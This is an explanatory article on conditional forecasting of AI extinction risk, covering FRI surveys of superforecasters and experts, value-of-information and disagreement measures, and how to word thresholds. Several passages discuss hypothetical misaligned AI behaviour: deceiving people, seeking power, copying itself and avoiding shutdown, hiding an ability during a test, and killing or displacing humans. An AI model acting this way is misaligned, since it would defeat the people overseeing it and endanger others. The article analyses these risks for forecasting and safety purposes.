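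A team at FRI then turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions. Where possible, the team adjusted the numbers in a question so that neither answer was close to certain. This helps only up to a point, because reaching an easier threshold is usually weaker evidence. Suppose the evaluators in the running example only had to show that an AI system could copy itself in a test designed to make copying easy. Their chance of success might rise from 30% to 80%, but success could then raise the forecaster's estimate to at most 12.5%.

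Rating 75 questions carefully would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each. Five colleagues and collaborators of the researchers stood in for the experts, ranking the questions as they thought worried experts would. The researchers kept 13 questions, 11 from the interviews and two popular ones from the forecasting site Metaculus. They chose most of these for their high value of information, or because the answer seemed likely to narrow the disagreement between the two groups. To check the screening, they also kept two questions drawn at random from the bottom half.

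The same eight superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13 questions. Eleven experts answered three or six questions each, so only four to six experts rated any one question. The superforecasters' average P(U) was 0.25% and the experts' was 17%.

The screening did not work well for the experts. One of the two random questions, about AI buying goods and services on its own, came second among the 2030 questions the experts rated. The stand-ins' rankings of the 2030 questions were strongly *negatively* correlated with the experts' ratings. McCaslin and colleagues concede that many of the discarded questions might have done better than the ones they kept. The results are therefore a poor guide to the best near-term threshold for a worried expert.

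### What each group found informative

The table gives the main ratings. The chances and relative risks are averages of individual answers, and the researchers calculated each person's percent of maximum before averaging. The question about mass deaths comes from a later survey that only superforecasters took.

| Threshold | Deadline | Superforecasters: chance | Relative risk | Percent of maximum | Experts: chance | Relative risk | Percent of maximum |
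|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment: AI cuts many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.55% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
| Deceptive AI: a costly incident in which a top lab's system deceived people | 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 0.98% | 66% | 1.1 | 0.85% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68% | 17% | 1.2 | 0.64% |
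| Specialists agree that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 1.37% | 25% | 0.8 | 0.18% |
| AI buys goods and services on a large scale without human involvement | 2030 | 35% | 1.0 | 0.02% | 54% | 1.6 | 0.98% |
| AI matches graduate students in a broad test | 2040 | 53% | 1.0 | 0.14% | 60% | 1.4 | 4.19% |
| Power-seeking: developers shut down an expensive AI that was trying to gain power | 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% | 54% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
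| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6% | 23 | 6.34% | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| High spending on AI, alignment looks very hard, politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 38% | 1.3 | 0.54% | 19% | 4.2 | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% | 46% | 1.5 | 14.71% |

Most of these percentages are low. Even the best threshold for 2030 would reduce the experts' uncertainty about extinction by only a little over 1%. The 6.7% in the running example is higher than the superforecasters' average for any question they rated, so finding a real threshold that informative would be a good result for a forecaster.

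The experts and the superforecasters both valued thresholds in which AI does concrete harm. The experts also cared about how capable AI becomes and whether anyone has aligned it with its makers' goals. In the interviews, 15 of the 21 experts had named signs related to alignment, and 10 had named concrete harms. The superforecasters put little value on the alignment questions. The two groups disagreed most about "no aligned AGI", which the experts found the most informative question.

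Part of the disagreement may be about what "no aligned AGI by 2070" would mean. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters read it as a sign that there would be no AGI at all, which would explain why it lowered their estimates on average. Someone who expects AGI well before 2070 would read it as a sign that AGI exists and nobody has aligned it. The experts' own answers probably also varied a good deal. The question scored 14.71% of the maximum, but it would have scored about 5% if every expert had held the group's average views, so some of them must have expected much larger changes than the average.

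The experts also found the later questions far more informative than the 2030 ones. The later questions averaged 5.9% of the maximum, and the 2030 ones averaged 0.63% (p = .043). This result held when the researchers removed any one question or any one expert. The experts thought the two sets of events about equally likely, at 44% for the later ones and 42% for those in 2030, so the difference comes from how much they would update. The average relative risk was 1.8 for the later questions and 1.2 for the 2030 ones. Perhaps they felt that, whatever happens by 2030, people would still have decades to fix the problem or make it worse. The superforecasters saw no real difference, with averages of 1.5% and 1.2%.

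Most of the thresholds that worried experts can check soon would not change their minds. A commitment about 2070 is also weak, because many of the people making it will have died by then.

One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked why a warning shot should make experts more worried, when it might just as easily frighten governments into acting. FRI replied that very few experts had rated each question, and that those experts may not have expected administrative disempowerment to provoke a useful response. It added that an overlapping group of worried forecasters had said that escalating, deadlier incidents would lower their estimates. This fits the earlier point that a warning shot can raise the probability of one of Carlsmith's premises and lower that of another.

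#### How far to trust the ratings

The superforecasters' highest score for 2030 depends on one forecaster, who gave administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance but said it would raise their P(doom) from 0.1% to 10%. Half of their P(doom) therefore comes from that 0.5% chance, and the question scores 25% of the maximum for this forecaster. The other seven barely updated, with an average relative risk of about 1. Without the outlier, the question's average score would drop from 3.55% to about 0.5%. The top score for mass deaths also depends on a single strong opinion.

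McCaslin and colleagues keep such answers in the average because an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger population. That's reasonable in principle, but this person's view doesn't seem to have been stable. In the one-minute round two months earlier, with the same wording, their answers put administrative disempowerment at 1.8% of their maximum instead of 25%.

Across all the superforecasters and all the 2030 questions, the correlation between the quick ratings and the careful ones was practically zero (0.03). In the quick round, every superforecaster rated the question about deep learning revenue as worthless, but in the careful round it came second. Their ratings of questions with later dates were much steadier. Some of the changes may reflect more thought, or news between the rounds. But if 20 minutes of thought can reorder the whole list, the careful ratings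 might also change after another 20 minutes.

No difference between two questions was statistically significant in either group, so the order of the rows is weak evidence about which threshold is best. A forecaster choosing from the list might do better to look for questions that respondents agreed were informative. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the superforecasters' answers, the power-seeking question scored higher than the other later questions 87% of the time, while mass deaths, despite its higher average, did so only 67% of the time. The superforecasters also broadly agreed that the question about pathogens was somewhat informative, although none of them put it above 5.2% of their maximum.

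More forecasters would help. McCaslin and colleagues have put four of the questions on Metaculus, where anyone can forecast whether each event will happen and how likely extinction is if it does or does not.

### Comparison with popular forecasting questions

The study also compared its questions with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, two sites where the public forecasts future events. The popular questions included whether an AI would pass a particular Turing test by 2030 and whether robots would beat human footballers by 2050. The superforecasters rated nine of the 13 interview questions above all ten popular ones. Among the questions for 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times more informative than the popular ones (p = .025). Among the later questions, they were eleven times more informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p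 = .10).

Without the outlier on administrative disempowerment, the ratio for 2030 would still be around six, so that answer does not explain the whole result. But the interview questions had an advantage, because the researchers chose many of them for having scored well with these same superforecasters in the quick round. They chose the popular questions by the number of people taking part. A question can be popular just because the event is interesting, and nobody had written these to be informative about extinction. The comparison is good evidence that choosing thresholds for their VOI works better than borrowing popular ones, but much weaker evidence that this requires two dozen expert interviews.

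There may be ways to find thresholds that take less work. *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes a session at a 2023 forecasting conference where half the room proposed thresholds for a hard question and the other half rated them. The raters also judged thresholds that a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 had written, without knowing which were which, and on average they rated the model's as more informative. The test was very small and did not concern extinction, but GPT-3.5 was a weak model by current standards. Generating candidates is probably no longer the difficult part. Somebody still has to estimate how likely each threshold is to be reached and how much that would change their forecast.

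### Several thresholds together

A forecaster can combine several modest thresholds, and how much they add together depends on how far they overlap. Suppose the forecaster in the running example picks a second threshold, also with a 30% chance of being reached. Reaching it would also raise her estimate from 10% to 20% if she did not yet know whether the first had been reached. If the second threshold is another laboratory repeating the same test, and the two results always agree, it adds nothing and she stays at 6.7% of the maximum.

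At the other extreme, the new threshold could be separate evidence. For example, it might concern whether governments can enforce safety rules. Suppose that among the futures that end in extinction, knowing about one threshold is no help in predicting the other, and that the same is true among those that don't. Her 1,000 futures then divide like this:

| Thresholds that happen | Futures | Ending in extinction | P(doom) |
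|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 36 | 36% |
| Only one | 400 | 48 | 12% |
| Neither | 500 | 16 | 3.2% |

Together the two thresholds are worth about 13% of the maximum, nearly twice as much as one alone. If both are reached, she multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio of 2.25 twice, which raises her estimate from 10% to 36%. Most real pairs will fall between these extremes. She can't tell from ratings of single thresholds how much they overlap, so she has to estimate the combinations themselves.

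McCaslin and colleagues asked seven of their superforecasters to do this for administrative disempowerment, cheap extinction-level pathogens, mass deaths with an ineffectual response, and power-seeking. These four yes-or-no questions have sixteen possible combinations of answers. Each superforecaster estimated how likely each combination was and how likely extinction would be if it occurred. The averaged answers make up a conditional tree, a diagram that branches at each threshold, with an estimate of U at the end of each path.

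In the tree, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction is 0.94% before it is known whether any threshold is reached. It rises to 6.21% if the pathogens become feasible and the mass deaths also happen. They gave a 2.82% chance that both would happen, so this case accounts for nearly a fifth of their total estimated risk. If neither happens, their estimate roughly halves. If all four warning signs occur, it rises to about 10%, or 10.7 times the starting figure, and if none occurs, it falls to about 0.3%, a relative risk of 0.3.

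Even all four warning signs together would leave this group's estimate below the 17% that the experts gave before any of them had happened. Mass deaths had a relative risk of 23 on its own in the earlier survey but only 10.7 in combination with the three other warning signs, probably because the two figures were averaged differently. The earlier figure averages each person's own multiplier, so someone who starts very low and multiplies their estimate by a hundred can dominate it. The tree averages the probabilities before calculating the multiplier, which gives more weight to people whose probabilities are high.

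The starting estimate is also less stable than it looks. The same group had averaged 0.25% in July 2023, and by the time of this survey, in early 2024, two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues say the cause may have been events in the intervening months or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios. Either way, before any of the study's deadlines had passed, both estimates had changed by more than most of its thresholds would have changed them.

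## Finding thresholds that would move both worried and skeptical forecasters

A threshold can be very informative to each of two people without helping to settle their disagreement. FRI's 2023 adversarial collaboration between 11 worried and 11 skeptical participants looked for thresholds that would bring the two groups closer together. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree try to state each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

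The skeptics in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, were nine superforecasters and two AI experts who had all put extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. U was an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts a million years.

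For eight weeks the participants argued on a forum, and every two weeks each of them had a call with a member of the other group. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible thresholds. The participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and an hour on each of four, estimating the chance of reaching each threshold and the chance of catastrophe if it was reached.

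At the end, the two groups were almost as far apart as before. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six cited policy responses to AI that spring, so the discussions may have contributed little to this small convergence.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the groups' disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding in one place and strong evidence in another. Moderate seems right, because people can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Lasting disagreement is also common in adversarial collaborations like this one. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration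 from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave complicated answers.

### Value of discrimination

VOI measures how much one person expects to learn, so it can't show whether a threshold would bring two people's estimates closer. Rosenberg and colleagues describe two imaginary forecasters, one worried and one skeptical. Each has a threshold about as informative as the best one for a typical member of their group. The worried forecaster starts with a P(doom) of 25%. Her threshold has a 20% chance of being reached, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%. Missing it would raise her estimate to 29.7%. The skeptic starts at 1% and has a different threshold, also with a 20% chance of being reached. Reaching it would raise his estimate to 3.37%, and missing it would lower it to 0.41%. Her threshold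 gives her about 5% of the maximum VOI, and his gives him about 9.5%.

Suppose that the two thresholds are independent and that both people accept the 20% chances. The gap between them starts at 24 percentage points and can change in four ways:

| Thresholds reached | Chance | Worried forecaster | Skeptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64% | 29.7% | 0.41% | 29.3 |
| Only the skeptic's | 16% | 29.7% | 3.37% | 26.3 |
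| Only the worried forecaster's | 16% | 6.2% | 0.41% | 5.8 |
| Both | 4% | 6.2% | 3.37% | 2.8 |

There is an 80% chance that the two forecasters end up further apart, and the average gap between them is still 24 points. Because of conservation of expected evidence, two people can expect a threshold to bring them closer together on average only if they disagree about how likely it is to be reached.

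Rosenberg and colleagues measure the expected change in disagreement with the value of discrimination (VOD):

VOD = disagreement now − [P(C) × disagreement if C + P(not C) × disagreement if not C]

VOD is positive if two people should expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and negative if they should expect to disagree more. The researchers measure the disagreement between estimates a and b by adding the Kullback-Leibler divergence in both directions, D(a, b) + D(b, a). Each term is how much accuracy one person would gain by adopting the other's estimate if the other is right. Because the two people may also disagree about P(C), the researchers multiply the two people's odds on C and take the square root, which gives odds between the two.

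A threshold would be nearly perfect if forecasters disagreed only about how likely it was to be reached. For example, one forecaster might put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and another at 40%, while both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. The first gives such growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. Learning whether the growth happens would remove 99% of their disagreement.

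### The best shared threshold

The project found nothing close to that. Its best shared threshold is reached if METR or a similar body concludes by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The running example uses a simplified version of this threshold.

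There are 121 ways to pair a worried participant with a skeptic. The METR threshold, in one of two slightly different wordings, was the best 2030 threshold for reducing disagreement in 49 of these pairs. The next best threshold came first for only seven. The medians from the hour-long forecasts were:

| Group | P(doom) at the start | Chance of the METR finding | P(doom) if METR finds it | P(doom) if not |
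|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 25% | 25% | 22.78% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |

The worried group's figures don't average out because they are group medians. The median stayed at 25% after a positive finding, although members reacted differently. Some would become more worried because the finding would mean that dangerous AI had arrived early. Others would be reassured that evaluators could catch such abilities in time, and a few couldn't tell which effect was larger. Nearly all the skeptics would become more worried, because a real demonstration would persuade them in a way that theoretical arguments about AI risk had not.

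The figure that FRI reports for the whole disagreement comes from the pair in the middle of the ranking, a skeptic it calls Blake and a worried participant it calls Yael:

| | P(doom) now | Chance of the METR finding | P(doom) if METR finds it | P(doom) if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in points | 22.7 | | 30.3 | 19.2 |

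Combining their odds gives the finding a 22% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the pair's disagreement would shrink by 5.35% on average, from 22.7 points to 21.48. The 5.35% is correct for their measure of disagreement, but that measure isn't in percentage points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points. By either calculation, the best shared threshold would narrow the 23-point gap by only about one point.

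A positive finding would move Blake and Yael in the same direction, but it would move Yael much further, leaving them further apart than they are now. They would get closer only if 2030 passed without the finding, which both consider more likely. Yael would then be less worried because AI would have progressed for several more years without showing abilities that she thought might well appear. Her numbers imply a 72% chance of no such finding if humanity is safe and a 58% chance if a catastrophe is coming, so the absence of a finding would be mild evidence of safety.

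Blake and Yael also disagree about how much closer they should expect their estimates to get. The average gap stays at 22.7 points under Yael's probabilities but falls to 20.9 under Blake's, because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does and therefore expects her to lower her estimate. For another pair, in which the skeptic gave the finding a 1% chance and the worried participant gave it 55%, the same threshold would remove 23% of the disagreement.

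The METR result was fairly stable. The middle pair's disagreement shrank by 5.69% in the ten-minute version and 5.35% in the hour-long version. Forecasts changed much more on another question, which asked about two AI disasters by 2030, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. The worried group's median P(doom) if this happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought but 17% after an hour, so the event went from raising their estimate to lowering it. Even in the hour-long version, one worried participant would have gone to 90% and another to 6%.

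### What else each group would learn from

The two groups' other important thresholds hardly overlapped. The table gives medians for some of those with 2030 deadlines, and its last column shows the expected change in disagreement for the middle pair on each question.

| Threshold by 2030 | Worried: chance | P(doom) if reached | Percent of maximum | Skeptics: chance | P(doom) if reached | Percent of maximum | Disagreement |
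|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their P(doom) has halved | 20% | 6% | 2.43% | 3% | 0.10% | 0% | rises 10.33% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2.04% | 2% | 0.20% | 0% | falls 2.11% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 1.51% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.01% | rises 1.95% |
| The US adopts at least four of 12 proposed AI policies | 65% | 20% | 0.40% | 15% | 0.10% | 0.01% | rises 7.10% |
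| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 0.43% | 5% | 1% | 1.15% | falls 0.57% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 0% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.45% | no change |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% | 30% | 0.38% | 5% | 0.20% | 0.04% | falls 2.01% |

The worried group would update most on progress or lack of progress on alignment. The skeptics would update more on lethal technology and on AI actually seeking power or interfering in an election. The median participant in each group would not update at all on three popular topics: whether US economic growth averages 4% a year, whether the government requires AI systems to pass tests before release, and whether AI becomes a partisan issue.

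The policy question shows how asking about a reassuring event can increase expected disagreement. The worried group thought the policies fairly likely and would find them reassuring, while the skeptics thought them unlikely. If the skeptics are right, the worried group won't get that reassurance and will move further from the skeptics' view. But the expected increase in disagreement disappeared when participants spent an hour on a slightly stricter version of the question, which the worried group gave a 36% chance and the skeptics gave 50%.

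### Why most of the disagreement would survive 2030

If METR found that AI had dangerous abilities, the worried group's median forecast would be 25% and the skeptics' would be 1%, so most of their disagreement is about what would happen after such a finding. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would update on several thresholds together, and somebody may yet find a better threshold. Still, skeptics can't consider a large increase in their own forecasts likely. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%.

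The two groups disagree partly about how fast AI will take over from people. Both expect AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the worried group. But the skeptics think that the remaining tasks may matter a great deal, that robots will lag behind software, and that businesses will be slow to adopt new systems. They also give a 20% chance that powerful AI will exist by 2100 without being in wide use, compared with the worried group's 4%. These expectations explain why the skeptics foresee powerful AI this century but don't expect it to displace humans as the main force in the world until 2450, a forecast that very few events by 2030 could test.

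The groups also disagree about what goals advanced AI would have. The worried group's median probability that AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 was 12%, about 600 times the skeptics' 0.02%. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the medians were only about 17 times apart, at 0.5% and 0.03%. The skeptics argued that few of the goals an AI might have would require getting rid of humanity, and that deception and violence have drawbacks. Worried participants replied that an AI with almost any goal could use the resources people depend on, and might try to stop people from interfering.

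Many skeptics think even an advanced AI would find it very hard to kill everyone, which explains part of the gap between them and the worried group. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the worried group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. Those medians are much closer in relative terms than the ones for existential catastrophe. But they still differ by a factor of 32, so doubts about whether AI could kill everyone can't be the main reason the groups disagree.

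The two groups also disagree about how society will respond. The skeptics expect people to notice dangerous behavior and restrain AI before it is too late, while the worried group expects competition to push developers into taking risks. Some evidence about this should appear by 2030, but the participants might not agree on what it means. They disagreed, for example, about what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The worried group's median probability for such growth was 43%, and the skeptics' was 2%. Across both groups, ten people said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign that people can control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI is close.

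These disputes reflect a more general disagreement about how to forecast unusual events. The skeptics tend to think that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the worried group tends to think that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed in the same way, and no event by 2030 is likely to settle which starting assumption is better.

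### Whether a peer's change of mind is evidence

Each group's most informative 2030 threshold was a change of mind among people like its own members. The skeptics would learn most if superforecasters became worried, and the worried group would learn most if alignment researchers became less worried. Of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven would not update at all. The worried group would give superforecasters' views a little weight.

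Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated their peers' opinions as a sign of new information, rather than just following the group. If a careful person has changed her mind by 2030, she has probably seen something that would persuade others who reason as she does. Her change of mind is legitimate evidence as long as it is more likely in futures where the danger is real, but it is weak evidence if fashion or pressure from colleagues would have changed her mind anyway.

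This evidence is easy to count twice. Suppose the forecaster in the running example, who is at 10%, hears that a trusted colleague has become much more worried. She thinks this is twice as likely to happen if extinction is coming as if it is not, so she moves to 18%. Then she reads the paper that persuaded her colleague, which she also considers twice as likely if extinction is coming. If the paper alone changed her colleague's mind, she should stay at 18%. Updating again would take her to 31%. She could make the same mistake with the five alignment researchers, who may all be reacting to one result.

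Another problem with the superforecaster threshold is that the nine superforecasters in this project were partly predicting their own future opinions. The threshold refers to a new survey of the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, and all nine had taken part in that tournament. If each waited for the others to become worried, they might all stay unpersuaded by evidence that should change their minds.

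Even if a peer's future change of mind is good evidence, it is hard to see why forecasters should ignore the other group's present opinion. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that two rational people must have identical current estimates if they started with the same prior probabilities and their estimates and rationality are common knowledge between them. The paper notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. It clearly fails here, because the skeptics start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group starts from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

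So the two groups can keep disagreeing without either being irrational. But anyone who would update on her peers' forecasts and ignore the other group's needs a reason to think her peers are better judges of this question. Neither superforecasters nor alignment researchers have a record of forecasting events many decades away. Most of the project's questions resolve by 2030, and the answers will show which group predicted AI better over seven years. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a better record over that period should count in favor of a group's forecast for 2100.

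## Wording the threshold and collecting the conditional estimates

Even the METR threshold, the best one the adversarial collaboration found for both groups, was open to misreading. It required AI models to resist attempts to shut them down "in the wild", and one reader of the study couldn't tell how hard that was. A model might only need to rent servers from several cloud companies, so that if somebody shut down one copy, the others could start a replacement. Or it might need to break into secure private computing clusters and spread itself across them, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers.

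Two people could read the question differently without noticing. Suppose both have a P(doom) of 10%. One thinks a model that can rent servers would reach the threshold, gives that a 30% chance, and would raise her P(doom) to 20% if it happened. The other thinks the model would have to be able to break into clusters, gives that a 5% chance, and would move to 40%. Their estimates may differ only because they read the question differently. If METR then finds a model that can rent servers but can't break into clusters, the first will double her P(doom) and the second will think the threshold hasn't been reached.

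### From a worry to a forecasting question

The experts whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed mostly offered rough ideas, along the lines of "major progress in interpretability by 2030" (interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an AI model). The researchers didn't ask them to write precise rules, because they thought this would waste interview time and wasn't what experts are best at. Instead, a question writer drafted several versions of each idea and used a template to compare them on five points:

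- how much of the original idea the version captured
- how efficiently it did so
- in which imaginable cases it would give a false positive or a false negative
- how practical it would be to establish the answer
- how much mental effort it would demand from forecasters

The writer and a reviewer then chose a version and wrote its resolution criteria, the rules for later deciding whether the question resolves as true or false.

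The first choice is which event to use as the threshold. The running example uses an ability, which evaluators can demonstrate in a test. FRI's power-seeking question requires a human reaction: developers must try to disable or destroy an AI that cost more than $5 million, after it hoards resources, manipulates people or does something similar. This is easier to judge, but power-seeking that nobody notices doesn't count. Some events are hard to define. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and a reader wondered whether this included people choosing to follow AI advisers that really did represent their interests. The two groups' median dates were 2045 and 2450, and some of that gap may come from forecasters interpreting this point differently.

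Next comes the level, where a word like "many" has to become a number. For administrative disempowerment, it is enough that AI systems in one country do any of these things by 2030:

- freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population, or assets worth 0.5% of GDP, for more than a year
- keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
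- limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for a year

Each item is fairly clear, but the threshold is only as hard to reach as its easiest item. A badly designed content filter in one small country might be enough to reach it, and few people would become more worried about extinction because of that.

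The deadline needs a rule about which date counts. If the deadline is the end of 2030, evaluators could find the ability in a December test but not publish the result until February 2031. The deadline also has to suit the forecaster. McCaslin and colleagues first asked everyone about 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these years were such a poor fit for people who expected advanced AI soon that the interviewers let participants choose their own.

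The organization that judges the result may also change its name, as METR did, or close, or lose access to the best models, so the resolution criteria should specify who takes over. The ultimate question also needs a rule for deciding whether AI caused the outcome. Under the 2022 tournament's rules, extinction counted as due to AI only if it would have been extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement in the year before, so extinction after a slow decline that AI set off decades earlier might not qualify.

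Once the wording is settled, it helps to look for cases that it would get wrong. The forecaster in the running example, who is waiting for independent evaluators to report self-copying, might think of these cases:

| What happens by the end of 2030 | Does it count as worded? | Does the ability exist? |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself after testers hand it the passwords | Yes | Probably not |
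| A developer finds the ability in an unreleased model and keeps quiet | No | Yes |
| A model hides the ability during the test | No | Yes |
| No independent evaluator gets access to the best models | No | Unknown |

She can fix the first case by ruling out help that a model wouldn't get outside a test. Better wording won't do much about the other three, so she has to allow for them in her estimates. Suppose they lower her estimate of the chance of an official finding from 30% to 20%, and a finding would still raise her P(doom) to 20%. If the deadline then passed without a finding, her P(doom) would fall to 7.5% instead of 5.7%. Each change to the wording also makes the question longer and easier to misread, so at some point it is better to accept a rare wrong answer.

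### What the threshold indicates and what it causes

A threshold can be a sign of danger without causing it, so forecasters can't infer from a conditional estimate alone what would happen if somebody brought the threshold about. Scott Alexander gives a political example in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on Astral Codex Ten. Suppose somebody asks in 2025 whether a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may be yes even if voting for Democrats does the economy no harm, because a bad economy in 2026 would help them win and might also last into 2027.

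The same thing can happen with AI policy. Suppose a serious AI incident occurs in 200 of a forecaster's 1,000 futures. Congress passes a strict safety law in 100 of those 200 futures and in none of the other 800. The law halves the risk of extinction.

| Futures | Number | Ending in extinction | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident, no law | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Incident, no law | 100 | 40 | 40% |
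| Incident, then law | 100 | 20 | 20% |

Her P(doom) today is 10%. If she learns only that the law has passed, she should raise it to 20%, because she can infer that there was an incident. But the law itself makes everyone safer. Her P(doom) would be 8% if Congress were certain to pass the law after any incident, and 12% if it were certain not to. An official who saw only that P(doom) is 10% overall and 20% with the law might oppose a law that halves the danger.

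This is the main objection to choosing policies with conditional prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome assuming some condition is met and get their money back if it isn't. Such markets are appealing because they could in principle show how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. According to Alexander, markets have been slow to try this because the refunds are a nuisance and sports betting attracts more customers. He also thinks markets can't answer the causal question at all, because they can only pay out on events people can observe.

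That seems slightly too strong. If Congress decided by lottery, the law's passing would not be evidence about the danger, and the difference between the two conditional prices would measure what traders expect the law to do. But Congress is unlikely to decide that way. Traders could also bet separately on futures with and without an incident. In the table, P(doom) after an incident is 40% without the law and 20% with it, and that difference is the law's true effect. This works only if nothing else about an incident affects both the danger and the vote, but worse incidents would probably be more likely to lead to laws. Each further yes-or-no factor doubles the number of combinations, so ten factors would need 1,024, far too many for a market.

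AI forecasters could answer that many questions. Alexander reports that at least one company is trying something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. FRI is testing the idea on Freeciv, a strategy game modeled on *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, so they can compare a causal forecast with the actual effect. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but the test should at least show whether AI systems confuse causes with signs.

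Someone who only wants to update her P(doom) doesn't need the causal answer, but her estimate does assume that the threshold is reached in roughly the way she imagined. If a developer trained a model specifically to pass the self-copying test, its success would be weaker evidence of how far AI in general had advanced, and her 20% would no longer apply.

### Collecting and checking one person's estimates

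Anyone can give conditional estimates for the four thresholds that McCaslin and colleagues put on Metaculus in August 2024. Each threshold has a "conditional pair", one forecast of extinction if the threshold is reached and one if it isn't. Once a threshold is decided, one forecast in the pair can never be scored, and the other becomes an ordinary forecast of extinction that can't be scored until the series ends in July 2100. So the community's current forecasts show what its members believe, but their accuracy won't be known for decades.

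In their own surveys, McCaslin and colleagues asked for P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), and calculated P(U|not C). The survey software checked that P(C) × P(U|C) was less than P(U), as it has to be. It prompted people who failed the check to revise, and the researchers later contacted anyone whose answers still didn't fit. Dividing by P(C) gives the limit in a more useful form:

P(U|C) ≤ P(U)/P(C)

The relative risk can't exceed 1/P(C), where P(C) is the probability of reaching the threshold. Reaching a threshold that had a 50% chance can at most double a P(doom) estimate, and reaching one that had a 10% chance can at most multiply it by ten.

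A very high P(doom) also puts a lower limit on the conditional estimate. Suppose someone at 90% gives a reassuring threshold a 30% chance of being reached. Of her 1,000 futures, 900 end in extinction, and at most 700 of those can be futures where the threshold is not reached. At least 200 of the 300 futures that reach it must therefore end in extinction, so her estimate if the threshold is reached can't be below about 67%. FRI's check wouldn't catch an estimate below that limit.

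The other check is that the weighted average of the two conditional estimates must equal P(U), by the law of total probability. If the forecaster in the running example had said that missing the deadline would change her estimate to 9%, the average would be 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 9% = 12.3%, which doesn't match her 10%. Calculating the fourth number from the other three guarantees a match but hides mistakes like this one. It seems better to ask forecasters for all four numbers, or at least to show them the one they didn't give.

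For example, the superforecaster with the extreme view of administrative disempowerment gave the event a 0.5% chance, but half of their P(doom) came from scenarios in which it happened. Their estimate should therefore halve if 2030 ends without the event, which they considered 99.5% likely. Their answers pass FRI's check, but showing them the halved estimate would have been a good way to find out whether they meant those answers.

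Many of these numbers are far below 1%, and people have little practice estimating probabilities that small. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend training forecasters on such probabilities in simulated worlds and giving them response options fine enough to distinguish between them. A form that accepts only whole percentages would round the skeptics' 0.12% to zero, and the estimate would then stay at zero whether or not a threshold was reached.

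### Combining several people's estimates

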